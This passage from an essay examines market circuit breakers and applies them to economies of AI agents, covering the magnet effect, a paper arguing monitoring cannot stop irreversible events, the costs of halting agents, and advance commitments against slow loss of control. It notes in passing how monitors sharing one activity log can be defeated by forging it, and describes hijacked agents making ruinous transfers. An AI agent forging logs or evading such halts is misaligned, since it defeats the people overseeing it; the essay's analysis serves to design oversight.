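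The thresholds were probably too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had a strong reason to do so immediately. The equivalent US thresholds are further apart, at 7, 13 and 20 percent. But investors were also worried about slowing growth and uncertain regulation, so prices would probably have fallen that week even without a circuit breaker.

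### The rush before a halt

Economists call the tendency of prices to accelerate towards a trading limit the "magnet effect". In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, volatility and trading rose sharply as prices approached the trigger, which made a halt more likely. Their analysis of real market data supported these predictions. An earlier version, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), found that a breaker triggered by falling prices also tends to lower prices.

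The evidence from China is mixed. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of the two January days, concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed its adjustment to new information. Other researchers found no magnet effect in intraday data. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that hit their own daily price ceilings during the collapse. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the whole market was within 3 percent of a halt. But those shares were rising, so this doesn't show a rush to sell.

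The choice of trigger can affect how strong the rush is. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by volatility causes a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by price.

Agents could also rush to trade before a halt. An agent that needs computing power to finish a job might buy a week's supply as soon as it noticed the market was close to a halt. If many agents did this, they would cause the halt. Changing the threshold at random would make the halt harder to predict, though agents might then buy earlier to be safe.

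A pause works best when it stops whatever is causing the cascade. A five-second pause was enough in 2010. In China, investors still wanted to sell after a 15-minute pause, and had a new reason to hurry. In an agent market, someone would have to find out during the pause whether the agents would resume the same behavior afterward.

### The argument that monitoring can't prevent the worst events

Even a perfectly designed halt may do nothing to prevent the worst events. Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee argue that once agents are running, no monitoring or intervention policy changes the probability of an irreversible systemic event. They argue that this probability can only be changed beforehand, for example by removing dangerous actions from agents' reach or relying less on one shared model.

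They accept that monitoring works against reversible harm, such as a trading position that creeps towards its limit, provided the response is fast enough. But an irreversible act, such as sending a wire transfer, takes no time in their model. A monitor can't respond to the act before it happens, and afterwards it is too late. If such events happen at random at an average rate of Λ a year, the probability of at least one in T years is

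1 − e^(−ΛT)

This formula doesn't include the number of monitors, the alarm threshold or the power to intervene. If Λ is 0.01, the probability over ten years is 9.5 percent, even with 100 times as many monitors. Halving Λ would reduce it to 4.9 percent.

Some companies already set limits in advance instead of relying on staff to notice a problem afterwards. A trading firm's software, for example, rejects orders above a fixed size before they reach the exchange. Similarly, a company can remove a customer-service agent's ability to make payments instead of watching every payment it makes.

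The paper also gives reasons to expect less from monitoring even when there is time to react. Adding monitors helps little if they share a blind spot. Five monitors that read the same activity log can all miss the same fault, and forging that log can defeat all five. Better detection may also lead attackers to favour irreversible attacks, which detection can't stop. Firms will tend to spend too little on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to other firms. Nagaraj and Lee see this as a case for regulation.

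The main result assumes that the irreversible act is instantaneous. It also assumes that nothing the overseers do while the agents are running affects how often such acts occur or whether an agent enters a dangerous state. The result follows almost immediately from these assumptions. The paper's simulations generate the time of the catastrophe independently of the controls, so they don't test the assumptions.

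The first assumption fails for many payments. A bank can hold a large transfer for review, and a stablecoin wallet can require a waiting period before money leaves it. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that monitoring becomes more effective the further this delay exceeds the time needed to detect and react. They count the delay as prevention because someone has to build it in beforehand. This definition is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion sound stronger than it is. A one-hour delay is of little use unless someone monitoring the payments can spot the bad one within the hour.

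The second assumption is harder to accept for a runaway economy, where the harm would usually come from a long series of payments. An alarm that stops the series early prevents the later ones. Even a single disastrous act may have warning signs. Suppose a hijacked agent behaves oddly and, while it does, makes ruinous transfers at an average rate of 0.2 an hour. The probability of at least one ruinous transfer is 63 percent if nobody stops the agent for five hours, but 18 percent if an alarm leads someone to stop it after one hour. The model excludes this benefit by assuming that intervention can't change how long an agent stays in a dangerous state.

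Some disasters give no warning, such as a hidden flaw in a shared model that makes thousands of agents send irreversible payments at the same moment. No alarm could sound in time, so spending limits and settlement delays have to be in place already. These safeguards should stay just as strict when alarms are added.

Preventive measures such as separating markets and using several models would not be enough by themselves either. In a fleet where every agent affects every other equally, splitting the agents into two isolated groups halves the branching ratio, for example from 1.5 to 0.75. But Nagaraj and Lee warn that agents in separate groups might still influence each other through ordinary messages. Agents built on different models might also start to act alike if they defer to each other more under stress.

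### What a halt costs

A halt can interrupt purchases halfway. If x402 payments stopped just after settlement, a buyer might have paid for a dataset that never arrived, and if they stopped just before it, a seller might have prepared the data without being paid. The buyer's signed authorisation can also expire during a long halt. Sellers that settle many signed payments together could lose more. It would usually be better to block new purchases and let those under way finish, although the loop would then run for a few seconds longer.

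Reopening a market after a halt can set off another alarm. Suppose agents normally make 1,000 payments a minute and a halt lasts 15 minutes. If agents postpone all their purchases, 15,000 payments will be waiting when the market reopens. With the usual 1,000 new ones, the first minute could bring 16,000 payments, enough to trigger an alarm set at 10 times normal activity. Overseers could avoid this by raising the rate limit gradually, or each agent could wait a random time before trying again.

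A pause would also harm people who rely on agents. An agent might pay wages or reorder a patient's medicine, which is presumably why Tomašev and colleagues would pause only non-essential activity. They don't define "non-essential", however, and every operator would have a reason to call its own agents essential. Authorities would have to agree on a list of what is essential before an emergency. They would also need a plan for essential agents that turned out to be part of the loop.

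Reversing transactions after a halt could reduce the damage, at least for card payments. But if refunds were too easy, users and developers would have less reason to supervise their agents, and sellers couldn't be sure of keeping what they earned.

All this harm makes people reluctant to use the switch. A payment company that paused its customers' agents might lose those customers to a competitor that kept running. The person who ordered the pause would be blamed for the visible harm, and nobody could prove that the pause had prevented anything worse. People question even automatic halts. The US market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. MIT Sloan quotes Chen asking whether it was necessary to pause so often during "a major fundamental shock".

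Rules agreed in advance would help, because nobody would have to decide under pressure whether to halt agents. A law could protect companies that halt them in good faith, and an insurance fund could compensate customers for false alarms. If all competing payment companies had to follow the same rule, none would lose customers by being the first to act.

### Deciding during a slow drift

If people lost control slowly, they would have years to act, but stopping the agents would become harder the longer they waited. A company's staff could take over within a day if agents handled 5 percent of its purchases, but by the time agents handled 60 percent, the staff who knew how to do the work might have left. If activity grew by 3 percent a month, waiting another month would always seem reasonable, but after twelve such decisions activity would be 43 percent higher.

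A company could deal with this by choosing its response in advance. For example, it could commit to adding no more agents whenever staff are reviewing less than 2 percent of transactions. It could also make each agent's permission to spend money expire after 90 days unless a named person renews it, so an agent that everyone had lost track of would stop spending. People might renew permissions out of habit, just as they approve prompts without reading them, so the company could require whoever renews one to explain what the agent has been buying.

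The company could also switch its agents off for one ordinary day each year and have staff do the work. If the day cost $20,000 in lost business one year and $200,000 three years later, managers would know that a real halt was becoming much harder. They could then retrain staff or cut back on agents while they still had the choice.
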